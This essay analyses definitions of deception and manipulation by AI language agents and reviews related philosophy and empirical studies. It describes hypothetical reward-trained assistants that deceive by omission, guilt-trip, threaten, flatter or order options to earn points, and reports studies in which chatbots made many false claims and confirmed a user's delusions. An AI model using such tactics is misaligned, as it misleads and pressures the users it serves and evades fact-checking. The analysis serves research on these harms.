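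The omission makes little difference when Joan buys her ticket, since she registered a message about the time and price. But suppose she already has a ticket, and the assistant usually alerts passengers to changes. It has learned to stay silent about replacement buses because passengers who hear about them ask for refunds, and it loses a point for each refund. Joan hears nothing and keeps her ticket. The silence is deceptive if it means that nothing has changed. It is doubtful whether the silence can be manipulative, because Kenton and colleagues apparently thought that "registers something" did not cover silence without extra words, which they added only to the deception definition.

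The omission may be an oversight. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) lists keeping someone in the dark among the many things "manipulation" can refer to, so a definition that excludes the silent assistant is narrower than ordinary usage. Copying the missing words into the manipulation definition would make it cover this case.

Not all withholding can count as deception, however, because every answer leaves out almost everything the agent could have said. *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* (Cohen, 2023) draws on two philosophers' attempts to draw the line. James Mahon distinguishes deceiving people from merely keeping them ignorant. Thomas Carson allows that withholding information can be deception if there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional obligation to provide it.

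The 2021 definition can include Carson's condition without new wording, because silence conveys something only when people expect to be told otherwise. Passengers expect a rail company to warn them about a bus. They don't expect it to tell them that a coach firm sells the same trip for half the price, so its silence about the coach leaves Joan ignorant but does not deceive her. It is less settled what people expect of a general-purpose assistant. Someone who asks one for the best way to reach Edinburgh may well assume that it would have mentioned a cheap coach.

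### Is deception a kind of manipulation?

Under the 2021 definitions, most deception also seems to be manipulation. A false belief is the clearest example of a faulty mental state, so a falsehood usually meets both definitions if it works by being believed. This is an inference from the wording, as Kenton and colleagues say only that manipulation is similar to deception and deserves a separate discussion.

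Carroll and colleagues call deception a special case of manipulation because manipulation need not involve false beliefs. This implies that some manipulation is not deception, but it doesn't establish that all deception is manipulation, as their claim requires.

The silent assistant is one possible exception. Another arises because the definition of deception doesn't refer to belief. Suppose Joan thinks there is an even chance that "only two seats left" is a sales trick, but she buys a ticket anyway because she can't risk missing the trip. Her response would be appropriate if only two seats were left, but 140 are left, so the message is deceptive. Yet her doubt and her decision are both reasonable. Calling her mental state faulty because she gives a false claim a 50% chance of being true would make nearly all uncertainty faulty.

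Krstić and Saville (2019) draw a different conclusion about deception under uncertainty in *Deception (Under Uncertainty) as a Kind of Manipulation*. They argue that it need not add a false premise to the victim's reasoning but must manipulate her response, and is therefore covert manipulation. They also think that manipulation can use a person's reasoning without interfering with it. Their concept of manipulation would presumably cover Joan's cautious purchase, while the 2021 definition may not.

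Some philosophers hold that all manipulation is deception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Goodin proposed in 1980 that an influence is manipulative if it is deceptive and goes against the presumed will of the person it affects. Radim Bělohrad gave the most developed argument for this view in 2019. He claims that manipulators always hide their real intentions, and that this deceives the target by creating a false belief about the manipulator's state of mind.

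Cohen rejects both views and concludes that the two concepts only partly overlap. (In 2018 he had favoured treating deception as a subset of manipulation, though he didn't argue for it.)

His best counterexample to Bělohrad is a guilt trip. Over a trivial decision about her daughter's own life, a mother asks how her daughter can do this to her after all the hardship of raising her. The mother says nothing false and hides nothing, and the daughter knows exactly what her mother is doing, but the guilt trip still works.

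Like defenders of the hidden-influence account, Bělohrad replies that this is really coercion. Cohen answers with the example of drug company sales representatives. Companies often choose very attractive people to visit doctors, who know perfectly well what the visitors want. The attention is pleasant and affects what the doctors prescribe, but it would be absurd to say that anyone forced them. This seems right. Like Cohen's account, the 2021 definitions do not require manipulation to involve deception. Joan, for example, bought a ticket out of guilt without believing anything false.

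Cohen also argues that hiding an intention is not always deceptive. In his example, Nicole needs a shelf and asks her neighbour Isaac, a proud amateur carpenter who has had a stroke, to make it. Isaac thinks she wants his help, but she wants to restore his confidence. Cohen thinks Nicole manipulates Isaac without deceiving him, because she does need a shelf and people have no general duty to reveal their motives. He argues that such a duty would destroy their privacy.

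The privacy argument is much weaker for a language agent. An assistant that praises someone's carpentry because praise leads to renewals has no obvious right to keep that reason private. Kenton and colleagues' wish for cooperation also gives users some reason to expect disclosure. So a hidden aim that is innocent between neighbours might count as a deceptive omission by a language agent.

Cohen's strongest example against Krstić and Saville is a man named Smith, who wakes up in a foul mood and wants to avoid conversation. A passerby asks him whether the street leads to the market. Smith knows that it does but says "No clue!", and the passerby walks on. Smith has lied, but Cohen denies that he has manipulated anyone, because manipulators pay attention to how the other person's mind works and try to steer it. Smith only wants to be left alone, and his lie works without any insight into the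 passerby. Cohen admits that the example is not decisive, because there is no agreed theory of manipulation to test it against.

Suppose a software help-desk assistant earns more reward for shorter conversations. A customer asks how to get a refund, the assistant falsely replies that it has no information about refunds, and the customer leaves. Under the 2021 definitions, the reply is both deceptive and manipulative, because a false belief led the customer to leave and the short conversation benefits the assistant.

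Cohen clears Smith of manipulation because of Smith's attention and aims, which the 2021 definition leaves out by design. If we replaced them with something observable, such as whether the assistant adapts its messages to each person, a website that shows every visitor the same false "only two seats left" would not count as manipulating anyone. That seems worse than counting a brush-off as manipulation.

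Cohen also argues that if deception can be unintentional, some deception is not manipulation, because manipulation has to be intentional. This argument does not affect the 2021 definitions, which drop intent from both concepts.

### What fact-checking can catch

The difference between the two definitions matters when checking what an assistant writes. A program with access to the booking system could catch the false claim about two seats, but it would pass the plane crashes and the eleven searches because both are real. To catch the omission of the bus, it would need information about what the assistant left out and what Joan could reasonably expect to be told. Pressure can also rely on accurate statements, as in the threat to delete Dana's story.

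Kenton and colleagues suggest debate as one way to reduce deception. Two agents argue, and a human judge decides which one wins. They hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, which would make honesty the best strategy. An opposing agent could also counter some misleading truths, for example by giving Joan the accident rate for flying or mentioning the bus. It could remind her that she owes a program nothing, but she already knows that and still feels guilty.

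Debate also rewards agents for being convincing. Kenton and colleagues warn that a simple lie can be more convincing than a complicated truth, though they still think agents that can debate are probably better than agents that can't. The same reward could also favour appeals to fear or guilt if those persuade the judge.

These gaps matter even if deception is normally worse than manipulation, as Cohen argued in 2018. His reason was that avoiding falsehoods is a stricter duty than making sure that other people reason well about what we tell them. He notes that ordinary life is full of harmless manipulation, such as smiling to put someone at ease or choosing a good moment to ask a favour. But a company that checks only for falsehoods leaves its assistant free to use the harmful kinds as well. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a checker could have caught the false booking confirmations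 but would have had more trouble refuting the vague doubts about the weather that replaced them.

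## Where is the line between manipulation, legitimate persuasion and nudging?

If an assistant says nothing false, stirs up no misplaced emotion and makes no threats, its message can meet the definition of manipulation only by bypassing someone's rational deliberation. The line between manipulation and legitimate persuasion therefore depends mostly on what counts as bypassing, which Kenton and colleagues admitted is unclear.

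Their example of smoking images, taken from the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, partly clarifies what "bypassed" means. A picture of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet gives smokers no false belief, and the fear it causes is roughly in proportion to the danger. It also imposes no penalty on anyone who smokes anyway. The picture therefore meets neither the faulty-state clause nor the pressure clause, so it can only count because it bypasses deliberation. But smokers can see the picture and know why it is there, so "bypassed" must cover some influences that people notice.

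### Three meanings of "bypassed"

The word could mean at least three things:

- **No reasons:** the influence moves people without giving them a reason.
- **No awareness:** the influence works without people noticing it, as on the hidden-influence account.
- **No survival on reflection:** the influence would stop working if people thought about how it was affecting them.

These meanings give different results for a smoking warning, an accurate but moving charity appeal, and a smart suit at a job interview.

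| Influence | Gives no reasons? | Works outside awareness? | Would fail on reflection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic smoking warning | Yes, if the smoker already knows the risks | No | Probably not |
| Moving, accurate charity appeal | No, though emotion may add to the reasons | Partly | The donor might give less |
| Smart suit at an interview | Almost none | Often | Partly |

The same smoking warning can inform one person and merely disgust another. A smoker who didn't know that smoking damages blood vessels learns something from a picture of a gangrenous foot. A doctor who smokes already knows this, but the picture may still put her off smoking through disgust. One could reply that it also gives the doctor a better sense of what the disease would be like, which is relevant to her choice.

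Suppose a charity's letter tells the true story of a girl who needs an operation and includes her photograph. Her need is a good reason to give. But the photograph may double the donation even though it doesn't change her need, and donors may not realise that the charity chose this girl from forty because her picture raised the most money. A donor who thought about this might still give, but perhaps less.

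Interviewers can see a candidate's suit without noticing that it makes his answers sound better. If they thought about it, they would probably discount the suit, since nearly every candidate wears one. They might still mark down a candidate who wore swimming trunks, which would be reasonable because that choice is evidence about his judgment.

A language agent's fluent prose, confident tone and neat headings can influence people without giving them reasons, as a suit does. If all such influence bypasses deliberation, then a tidy answer is manipulative whenever its tidiness earns it a better rating, and an assistant trained on approval could hardly write well without manipulating people.

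Requiring that people be unaware of the influence avoids this result in some cases. Open tactics such as nagging are less of a problem for this requirement than for the hidden-influence account, because other clauses of the 2021 definition can cover them. But the requirement would exclude the smoking images and still cover many harmless effects, since few readers notice how a clear layout affects them.

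Asking whether an influence would survive reflection seems more promising, but it misses some of the strongest influences. Joan could think carefully about why the plane-crash stories frighten her and still be unable to stop picturing the wreckage. A better test is whether, on reflection, she would count what moved her as a reason for her choice. She would not count the mental picture as a reason to avoid flying, whereas most smokers would count the disease in the photograph as a reason to quit. By the same test, neat headings are a fair reason to rate an answer as easy to read, but not to believe it.

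### Manipulating people with good reasons

Even this test assumes that someone who acts on good reasons has not been manipulated. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) rejects this assumption. He argues that manipulation does not always bypass or subvert people's rational capacities, and gives a counterexample to each of several versions of the view that it does.

If bypassing a person's reasoning means not engaging it at all, manipulation doesn't always bypass reasoning. For example, a politician named Jones might privately doubt that God exists but quote Scripture to attract religious voters. His plan depends on their reasoning, because they have to infer that he shares their values.

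Manipulators can put people into a state in which they can't reason properly, as when officials frighten the public before introducing a security bill, but they can also exploit a bias that already exists. Gorin imagines a doctor, Rasmussin, who has decided against giving a scarce and expensive treatment to Ms. Jackson, a ninety-year-old who is determined to have it. Without frightening or confusing her, he tells her that 10% of patients do not survive the treatment, when he could have said that 90% do, and she "refuses" it.

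On a broader version of the view, manipulation prevents reason from serving its function of guiding people towards what they really have good reason to do. Gorin offers two counterexamples. In one, a man plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To make sure you will believe it, he spends the time giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and easily checked claims, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie.

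In the other, Candidate Green cares only about cutting greenhouse gas emissions, a goal that will not win her the election. She adopts whatever other policies are popular, argues for them well, and wins. She then aggressively pursues environmental policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin adds that the popular policies may even be the correct ones.

Gorin thinks that you and Green's voters are all manipulated, even though you respond to good reasons. He points out that manipulators care whether a reason works, not whether it is sound, and that sound reasons often work very well.

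The best reply is that both stories contain a false belief as well as good reasons. You think the man is advising you in good faith, and Green's voters presumably think her platform reflects her priorities. If the man and Green revealed their plans, their arguments would be just as sound, but he would lose your trust and she would lose votes. Gorin argues that you had no reason to distrust the man, because his departure meant he would never tell the lie. That seems unconvincing, since someone who plans to lie to you is untrustworthy even if he has to leave before he can do it.

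We can test this reply by removing the secrecy. Suppose Green announces that she took her other policies from opinion polls and that she cares only about emissions. Anyone who still votes for her because the policies are right could hardly complain of being manipulated. So it seems that the hidden aim made the original campaign manipulative, rather than the good reasons.

A language agent could behave like the man in Gorin's story. Suppose a bank's assistant earns 1 point whenever a customer opens the bank's investment account. For two months it gives Amir, a customer, excellent advice, because training has reinforced advice that makes customers more likely to accept a later recommendation. It even tells him about a rival bank's cheaper credit card, and he switches to it.

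The assistant gains nothing when Amir switches cards, so on a strict reading the advice does not meet the benefit clause. We could count Amir's growing trust as a benefit, since it raises the assistant's expected score, but the definition would still require one of the three causes. Amir thought about the advice and faced no pressure. He may wrongly believe that the assistant exists only to save him money, but he probably switched because the other card was cheaper. The advice is therefore not manipulative under the 2021 definition.

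If the assistant later recommends a bad investment account and Amir opens it out of misplaced trust, that recommendation is manipulative. A reviewer who reads one message at a time will see nothing wrong during the first two months. This is a problem for anyone who wants an early warning, but the reviewer's verdict seems right for the advice given in those months. If the investment account is also good, it is hard to say what Amir has lost. Under Klenk's indifference theory, the advice could still be manipulation, because the assistant gives it for its effect on sales.

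### Google DeepMind's later division

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), including Kenton and Everitt, draw the line differently from the 2021 paper. They use "persuasion" for any influence on beliefs or actions that a person can at least theoretically resist, and divide it into rational persuasion and manipulation.

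Both kinds of output are likely to convince users to form, strengthen or change a behaviour, belief or preference. Rationally persuasive output does this by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output meets two other conditions:

1. it exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information;
2. it does so in ways likely to "subvert or degrade" the autonomy, quality or integrity of the person's decision-making.

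Like the 2021 definition, this one does not mention intent, although El-Sayed and colleagues quote the definition by Susser and colleagues, which does. It also has no benefit clause, and it depends on an output's likely effect rather than its actual effect. A guilt trip that fails can therefore count as manipulative, and so can the plaintive goodnight message Dana receives from an assistant whose objective ignores session length. The 2021 definition covers neither. But "subvert or degrade" is hardly clearer than "bypass".

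El-Sayed and colleagues also report Blumenthal-Barby's distinction between influence that *bypasses* reason and influence that *counters* it. Influence bypasses reason when it works outside people's awareness and rational evaluation. It counters reason when it triggers emotions or desires that people are conscious of, even if these conflict with their considered judgment. Joan's picture of the wreckage counters her reason. If the 2021 clause said "bypassed or countered", it would cover her case without a loose reading of "bypassed".

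They distinguish harm caused by the process of persuasion from harm caused by its outcome. In their view, rational persuasion does no harm as a process, but its outcome can still be harmful. For example, someone might give you good reasons to feed a child a nutritious meal when neither of you knows the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. Manipulation harms a person's autonomy even when the outcome is good.

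They then list six mechanisms of AI persuasion and rank them by how likely the process is to do harm:

| Mechanism | Examples | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Fake expertise, posing as a human | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Gaslighting, threats, fearmongering | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism | Saying "I" and "me", simulating feelings | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Flattery, mirroring, agreeing with the user | Intermediate |
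| Alteration of choice environment | Defaults, framing, cherry-picking facts | Intermediate |
| Personalisation | Remembering users, adapting to their views | Lower |

Personalisation comes last because it can simply mean choosing the reason that matters to a particular person. An assistant might mention a train's speed to someone in a hurry and its lower emissions to someone worried about the climate. But personalisation can also make other mechanisms more effective, for example by directing frightening messages at anxious people.

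The list covers flattery, which no clause of the 2021 definition clearly addresses, but it gives no criterion for when a compliment becomes manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues describe their ranking as inexact and admit that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice. A fitness coach may cite solid evidence about exercise and shame a client about her body in the same conversation. If the client then joins the gym, it may be impossible to tell whether the evidence or the shaming persuaded her.

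### Persuasion by volume

Facts and evidence belong on the rational side of this division. They also seem to be what makes chatbots politically persuasive, although many of the claims chatbots present as facts are wrong. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models try to change the political opinions of tens of thousands of UK adults.

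The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking to a model. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing their final opinions with those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. They randomly assigned the models one of eight sets of instructions. In one, the model simply had to be as persuasive as it could. In others, it had to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or concentrate on facts and evidence.

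The instruction to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Appeals to moral values did worse than the basic instruction, and giving a model information about the participant added less than half a point. Across the eight instructions, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

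An AI fact-checker, which the researchers had compared with human professionals, rated 81% of the claims overall as accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, its share of accurate claims fell to 62%, from 78% under other instructions. It also made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10. People therefore heard roughly sixteen true claims and nine or ten false ones, instead of at most eight true claims and two false ones.

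The false claims do not seem to have been especially persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its accuracy fell slightly further, but it did not become significantly more persuasive. After accounting for the total number of claims, they found no evidence that inaccurate claims made the models more persuasive. They think the inaccuracy is more likely a by-product of making so many claims than the reason the models persuade people.

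This makes the faulty-state clause hard to apply. Suppose a voter's view shifts after a model gives her sixteen true claims and nine false ones. Her view might have shifted just as much if the model had replaced the false claims with true ones, but less if it had left them out. The definition requires her response to be "a result of" a faulty mental state, but does not specify which comparison to make. Leaving the false claims out seems the better comparison, because she believed them and they contributed to the shift, even if true claims could have had the same effect.

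The benefit clause is harder to apply. Most of the models were following an instruction to persuade, and changing someone's opinion did not advance their training objective. In one set-up, however, a second model chose from at least 12 possible replies the one it predicted would be most persuasive, so the system as a whole selected for changing people's opinions. Among the open-source models, this method raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, although nobody had asked the models to be less accurate.

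Even 25 true claims could be a problem in a nine-minute conversation, because that is about one every 22 seconds, far too fast for anyone to check. A listener may reasonably think that a person who knows so many supporting facts has studied the issue. That inference is much weaker with a chatbot, which could probably produce as many claims for the opposite side. El-Sayed and colleagues say that arguments in jargon the audience can't understand are manipulation masked as rational persuasion. Arguments that arrive too quickly to assess seem similar, though a listener who can read the transcript later is better able to assess them.

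Across the eight instructions, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.76, but its margin of uncertainty ran from 0.05 to 0.99. The participants all lived in the UK, were paid, and knew about the study beforehand, according to an expert comment published by Science Media Centre Spain. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to sit through long, fact-filled political conversations with a chatbot. Their study measured opinions, not behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) have since tested behaviour in two large preregistered experiments, and their main result is the title of their paper, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*.

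### Nudges and the missing neutral answer

An assistant can also influence a choice without making an argument. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler introduced the word "nudge" for subtle, non-coercive influences that lead people to better choices. More broadly, a nudge is a change in how options are presented that predictably shifts choices without removing options or making them much more costly. Kenton and colleagues do not discuss nudges in their paper.

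Three kinds of nudge are especially relevant to written answers. A default is what happens if the person does nothing, such as a box that is already ticked. Ordering determines what people see first, as when a cafeteria manager puts fruit at eye level. Framing is the choice between equivalent descriptions, such as Dr. Rasmussin's choice between "10% do not survive" and "90% survive".

Suppose someone asks an assistant to plan a weekend away. If she hasn't mentioned a budget, the assistant has to assume one. It has to put one city first, and it might describe the journey as "only four hours" or as "a four-hour train ride". Alphabetical order would favour Aberdeen over York. Random order would treat the cities equally across many users, but each user would still see one of them first. No answer is neutral, so the assistant can't avoid nudging her. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that every conversation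 structures information somehow, and object to structures that exploit biases to hide what is most relevant.

Some defenders of nudges conclude that deliberate framing is not manipulative, since some framing is inevitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a crowded subway and is bound to bump into other passengers. He takes advantage of this to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse this deliberate bump.

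This answer relies on Jones acting on purpose, which the 2021 definition does not require of a language agent. The benefit clause must therefore distinguish manipulation from legitimate influence. An assistant listing cities has to put one first, but it does not have to choose the one that raises its reward.

Whether a nudge bypasses deliberation depends on how it works. One view is that nudges exploit biases. For example, "10% do not survive" and "90% survive" report the same fact, so a person whose choice depends on the wording is responding to something that isn't a reason. Gorin stipulates that Ms. Jackson's own values would have made it rational for her to insist on the treatment.

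The philosopher Neil Levy argues that well-designed nudges give people reasons. Making an option the default or displaying it prominently can work as an implicit recommendation, and following one is often sensible. A diner who orders the first dish a waiter mentions may be taking advice rather than being tricked. A doctor who chooses to tell a patient how many people die from a treatment, rather than how many survive, is usually giving a warning.

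If Levy is right, a nudge can also mislead, as any recommendation can. Dr. Rasmussin's wording suggests that the treatment is too dangerous for Ms. Jackson, when he actually objects that it would be wasted on her, so his nudge satisfies the faulty-state clause. If the wording instead merely exploits a bias, it satisfies the bypassing clause. The two views therefore agree about bad nudges, at least in this case.

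The two views differ on good nudges. Suppose an assistant puts the most suitable hotel first and a user books it without reading further. On Levy's view, she sensibly relied on a recommendation, while on the other view the assistant bypassed her deliberation, even though she got the most suitable hotel. Gorin describes a similar case, in which a doctor uses framing to help a severely depressed patient choose what she would want on careful reflection. He thinks the framing stands in for her impaired reasoning, but he still calls it manipulation, though he does not think it is wrong.

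### Which hotel comes first?

To see what the 2021 definition implies, consider a hypothetical case in which three hotels in Lisbon suit users equally well. Each gets a third of the bookings when an assistant lists them in random order, but the Harbour Hotel gets half when it is always listed first.

If the assistant earns 1 point for each booking at the Harbour, listing that hotel first raises the expected reward from 0.33 to 0.50, so training will favour that order. Out of every 100 users, 50 will book the Harbour, and each of those bookings earns a point. But about 33 of them would have booked it anyway. The order changed the choice of only about 17 users, so the list can be manipulative only for them.

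The list must also have influenced those 17 users in a way that counts as manipulation. If they clicked on the first name out of habit, the list plausibly bypassed their deliberation. If they thought the assistant was recommending the Harbour as the best hotel, they had a false belief, because the three hotels were equally good. A user who compared all three and chose the Harbour for its balcony was not manipulated.

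Now suppose the assistant's reward depends only on whether all three hotels meet the user's requirements. It happens to list the Harbour first, and the same 17 users book it. The order nudges them just as strongly as before, but nothing in training favoured the Harbour over the others. Their bookings do not benefit the assistant, so under the definition it has not manipulated anyone.

The assistant could tell users that it earns a commission on the Harbour. This should correct the belief that first place means best, but it may not stop people from clicking on the first name out of habit.

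In practice, nobody can identify the 17 users. All 100 see the same list, and someone who books the Harbour out of habit leaves the same record as someone who would have chosen it anyway. The 2021 definition depends on what caused one person's response, but the evidence for a nudge exists only across many people. The 2024 definition is easier to use here because it depends on what an output is likely to do. A reviewer can compare bookings under the assistant's usual order with bookings under a random one, and check whether the assistant still lists the Harbour first when the commission is removed. Nobody has chosen the random order to sell a particular hotel, though it still isn't neutral for any single user.

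## Is it manipulation if the user would endorse the influence?

The 2021 definition doesn't depend on what the person thinks of the influence. A message can count as manipulation even if it helps the person, as with the guilt trip that gets Dana's tax return finished, and even if the person asked for it.

Suppose Colin has skipped his evening run for three weeks. On Sunday he tells a fitness assistant to shame him into running on any evening when he hasn't logged a run by seven. At five past seven on Tuesday, the assistant writes that a man who breaks promises to himself is worthless, and that his children are learning to quit by watching him. It says it will message him again every ten minutes until he goes. Colin feels awful, puts on his shoes and runs. The assistant earns 1 point for each logged run.

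Colin read the message and went for a run, which raised the reward. The pressure clause applies because staying on the sofa would have brought more insults from the assistant. The faulty-state clause probably applies too, since three missed weeks don't make anyone worthless, and shame that strong is out of proportion. It is less clear whether the bypassing clause applies, but the message is manipulative either way. Colin wanted something to cut short his deliberation, which at seven o'clock reliably ends with him watching television, but he could still think on the way to the front door.

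His request could change this verdict only by changing a fact that one of the clauses depends on. For example, he might hear the insults as a performance he ordered, as people in a boot-camp class don't take the instructor's contempt personally. He may then have no faulty belief and little real shame, but the pressure clause still applies because the messages keep coming.

Whether this verdict is a mistake depends on whether "manipulation" implies a lack of consent, as "theft" does. If I borrow your bicycle with your permission, I haven't stolen it, but a surgeon's incision is still an incision when the patient agrees to it. The agreement only makes it acceptable. Kenton and colleagues treat manipulation like the incision, since they want to know when it occurs and leave open whether it is wrong. That seems right for Colin. If his request removed the label, a reviewer looking for manipulative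 messages would miss the evening when the assistant brought up his children, which he hadn't asked it to do. It would be better to keep the label and record the request beside it.

### Four times to ask

Even if approval only affects whether an influence is acceptable, we have to decide when to ask for it.

| When we ask Colin | His answer | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday, before any message | Yes | He doesn't know exactly what the assistant will write |
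| Tuesday, while reading the message | "Stop" | This may be the reluctance he wanted help with |
| Three months later | He is grateful | The messages may have produced the gratitude |
| After seeing the evidence and thinking it over | Unknown | Someone has to choose the evidence and the time allowed |

Relying on prior consent respects people's plans, including plans to overrule themselves later. But the assistant may have influenced the consent itself. If it had learned in training that users in a "tough coach" mode log more runs, it might have spent two weeks hinting that gentle reminders don't work on people like Colin. His request on Sunday would then be partly a result of those hints. Prior consent is also little help in most cases, because people like Dana never agreed to anything.

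If the assistant obeys "stop", the arrangement fails on the evenings it was meant for, but if it ignores "stop", it can override a user who has changed his mind. Colin could avoid some of this by agreeing on Sunday that a cancellation takes effect after ten minutes. Relying on approval at the time can also err the other way when an influence is pleasant, since people usually approve of flattery while they are enjoying it.

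Judging an influence by the user's later approval is circular, because a successful influence can change the values the user judges it by. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives the extreme case in a footnote to *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, where he writes that brainwashed people would by definition be very happy, in hindsight, about what happened to them. After three months of insults, Colin might believe that he deserves contempt whenever he rests, and thank the assistant for its honesty. He might instead be fitter and pleased about it, and in either case he would say he was glad.

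The circularity is worse for an agent that learns from approval. The agent benefits from the user's approval, so if approval also excused the influence, the agent would be rewarded for manipulative messages and excused for them on the same grounds. Regret seems to be better evidence than approval. Influence that works usually pushes people towards gratitude, so if someone regrets it anyway, their regret is probably not just a product of the influence.

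### How people rated such conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar patterns in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. (Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.) They studied "situational disempowerment", which is broader than manipulation. People are disempowered in this sense to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

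To protect users' privacy, language models read the conversations, and the researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar ones. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then graded the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe *potential* for each kind of distortion. Potential was easier to judge than actual distortion, because a transcript rarely reveals a user's values. Over 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human grader's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

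About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. In one pattern, the assistant confirmed a user's theory that relatives and intelligence agencies were spying on him. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Signs of actual distortion were less common, appearing in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret following advice may never come back to say so.

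Some users asked for much the same thing as Colin. They called the assistant "Master", asked its permission for everyday decisions, and wanted it to "discipline" or "punish" them. Sharma and colleagues don't count deference as disempowering in itself, because adults sometimes choose to give up authority. They ask whether the deference leads to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that don't fit the person's values.

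To gauge users' opinions, the researchers used a separate set of over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, which users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average, for all three kinds. So did conversations in which users seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs. But approval was well below average where there were signs that users had acted, or judged, against their own values. Many of those users expressed regret. Users who had sent a message that the assistant drafted wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

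The study can't show that people approve at the time and regret it later, because nobody followed up with the same people. Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating covers a whole conversation, and the low ratings come from different conversations, which the model had selected partly because they contained regret. The results on false beliefs are more informative. Most users who acted on a distorted belief still held it, and users in this group rated their conversations highly. We would expect this if an influence can produce the approval that seems to excuse it.

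Users' high ratings of disempowering replies don't necessarily teach a model to produce them. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into such replies, sampled 32 replies to each, and used a preference model, which imitates human ratings, to select the best. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as the unselected replies. So the preference model neither discouraged disempowering replies nor favoured them as strongly as users' own ratings suggested.

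### Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions

If people judge badly under the influence of a message, we can ask what they would think in a better position to judge. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, builds a definition on this idea. He calls an AI system's statement manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move a person's behaviour further from what she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. She is in those conditions if:

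1. someone has presented her with all the available information relevant to the choice;
2. she has had enough time to deliberate, given how difficult the choice is.

"Available" means available to humanity, for example on the public internet. Tarsney, a philosopher, deliberately keeps the conditions modest by not assuming that the user draws the right conclusions from the information, reasons well or has unlimited time. Researchers could therefore put real people in roughly these conditions and find out what they endorse. Nobody can do that with perfectly rational people, and any claim about what they would want is likely to involve disputed views about rationality and value.

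"Endorse" refers to what would be appropriate in the user's actual circumstances. If she is worried about a mole, she should see a doctor, and her informed self would endorse the visit even if that self already knew the diagnosis and had no reason to go.

Tarsney's definition, like the 2021 one, doesn't require intent. He points out that a system able to persuade its operators to connect it to other computers is dangerous whatever is going on inside it. He also drops the benefit clause, because he thinks the training objective gives too narrow an idea of benefit, and inferring goals from behaviour brings back most of the difficulty of attributing preferences to machines. As a result, an honest mistake, such as the misread timetable, can count as manipulation even if the traveller never gives a rating.

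Tarsney accepts that this stretches the word, because he wants to hold AI to a stricter standard than people. We tolerate a car maker that advertises its safety award without mentioning a rival's award from a more credible organisation, because we expect this of each other and because people's abilities are similar enough to limit how far one can exploit another. An AI system could write personalised messages to millions of people, and might become far better than any human at misleading them without saying anything false. People may also trust it as blindly as Tarsney trusts his navigation app, which could easily send him past particular billboards. He adds, citing Owain Evans and colleagues, that strict rules may be easier to enforce on machines, and that a machine's right to lie matters less than a person's.

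Tarsney uses the person's own standard rather than an objective one to avoid paternalism. He doesn't want developers or regulators to decide what is good for everyone else. Under an objective standard of what is good for people, an assistant could exaggerate the short-term benefits of exercise to get someone moving, and this would not count as manipulation.

Without the message, Colin would have watched television instead of going for a run. Under Tarsney's definition, the message isn't manipulative if he would prefer the run to television after reading the evidence and thinking it over. This would be true even if he had never asked for the message. His request makes no difference under the 2021 definition either, but that definition counts the message as manipulative.

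The reason is that Tarsney judges the choice a message leads to, while Colin's request was about the means. On reflection, Colin might endorse the run and still be appalled by the remark about his children. Tarsney says he focuses on outcomes where Kenton and colleagues focus on process, but people can reasonably object to a process. In his own example, an exaggerated claim about exercise is not manipulative if it reaches someone who would endorse exercising anyway, though it may be deceptive. The definition rules out imposing other people's goals on Colin, but leaves an assistant fairly free to push him towards his own. It seems better to ask whether Colin would endorse the *influence* under semi-ideal conditions, since his request is at least some evidence about that.

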